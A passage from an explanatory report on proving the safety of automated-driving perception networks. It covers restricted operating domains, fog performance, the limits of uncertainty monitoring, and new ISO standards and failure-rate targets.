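A restricted operational design domain can help even more, because it reduces what the carmaker has to prove. If the car never drives itself in dense fog, the carmaker does not need to prove that its network can find pedestrians in such fog. It still needs evidence that the car recognises dense fog in time, and a safe way for the car to stop or hand over control.

The case for relying mainly on safeguards and restrictions is stronger when the required failure rate is very low. Training on simulated fog recovered only a small part of the accuracy that lidar detectors lost in dense fog, and no experiment with training data or regularisation has come close to demonstrating a miss rate as low as one in a million. But safeguards need testing too. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty can be wrong for the same reasons as its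 other outputs, and that they become less reliable on unfamiliar data, where they are most important for monitoring. Sämann and colleagues add that a car's limited computing power restricts how many redundant networks it can run.

Willers and colleagues leave open how much evidence is enough to settle a safety concern. They say engineers often cannot derive a test's passing score by analysis, so the industry needs to agree on thresholds through standards.

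### New standards under way

Standards bodies have started on this work. In 2026, ISO began turning the specification into a full standard in several parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will cover definitions and concepts. Work on two related technical reports began in June, as listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

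A new ISO standard gives developers a common way to show that virtual tests of automated driving are trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026). A carmaker that wants to use simulated fog in a safety case likewise has to show that the simulation is trustworthy.

Another project, led jointly by Chinese and US experts, aims to set numerical targets. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, quotes the researcher Li Bo as giving a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or 38 days for 100 cars that each drive eight hours a day. A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of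 20 mph could have ten failures a week and still meet the limit. The limit would be far too loose if a failure means hitting a pedestrian, but extremely strict if it means failing to detect one in a single frame.
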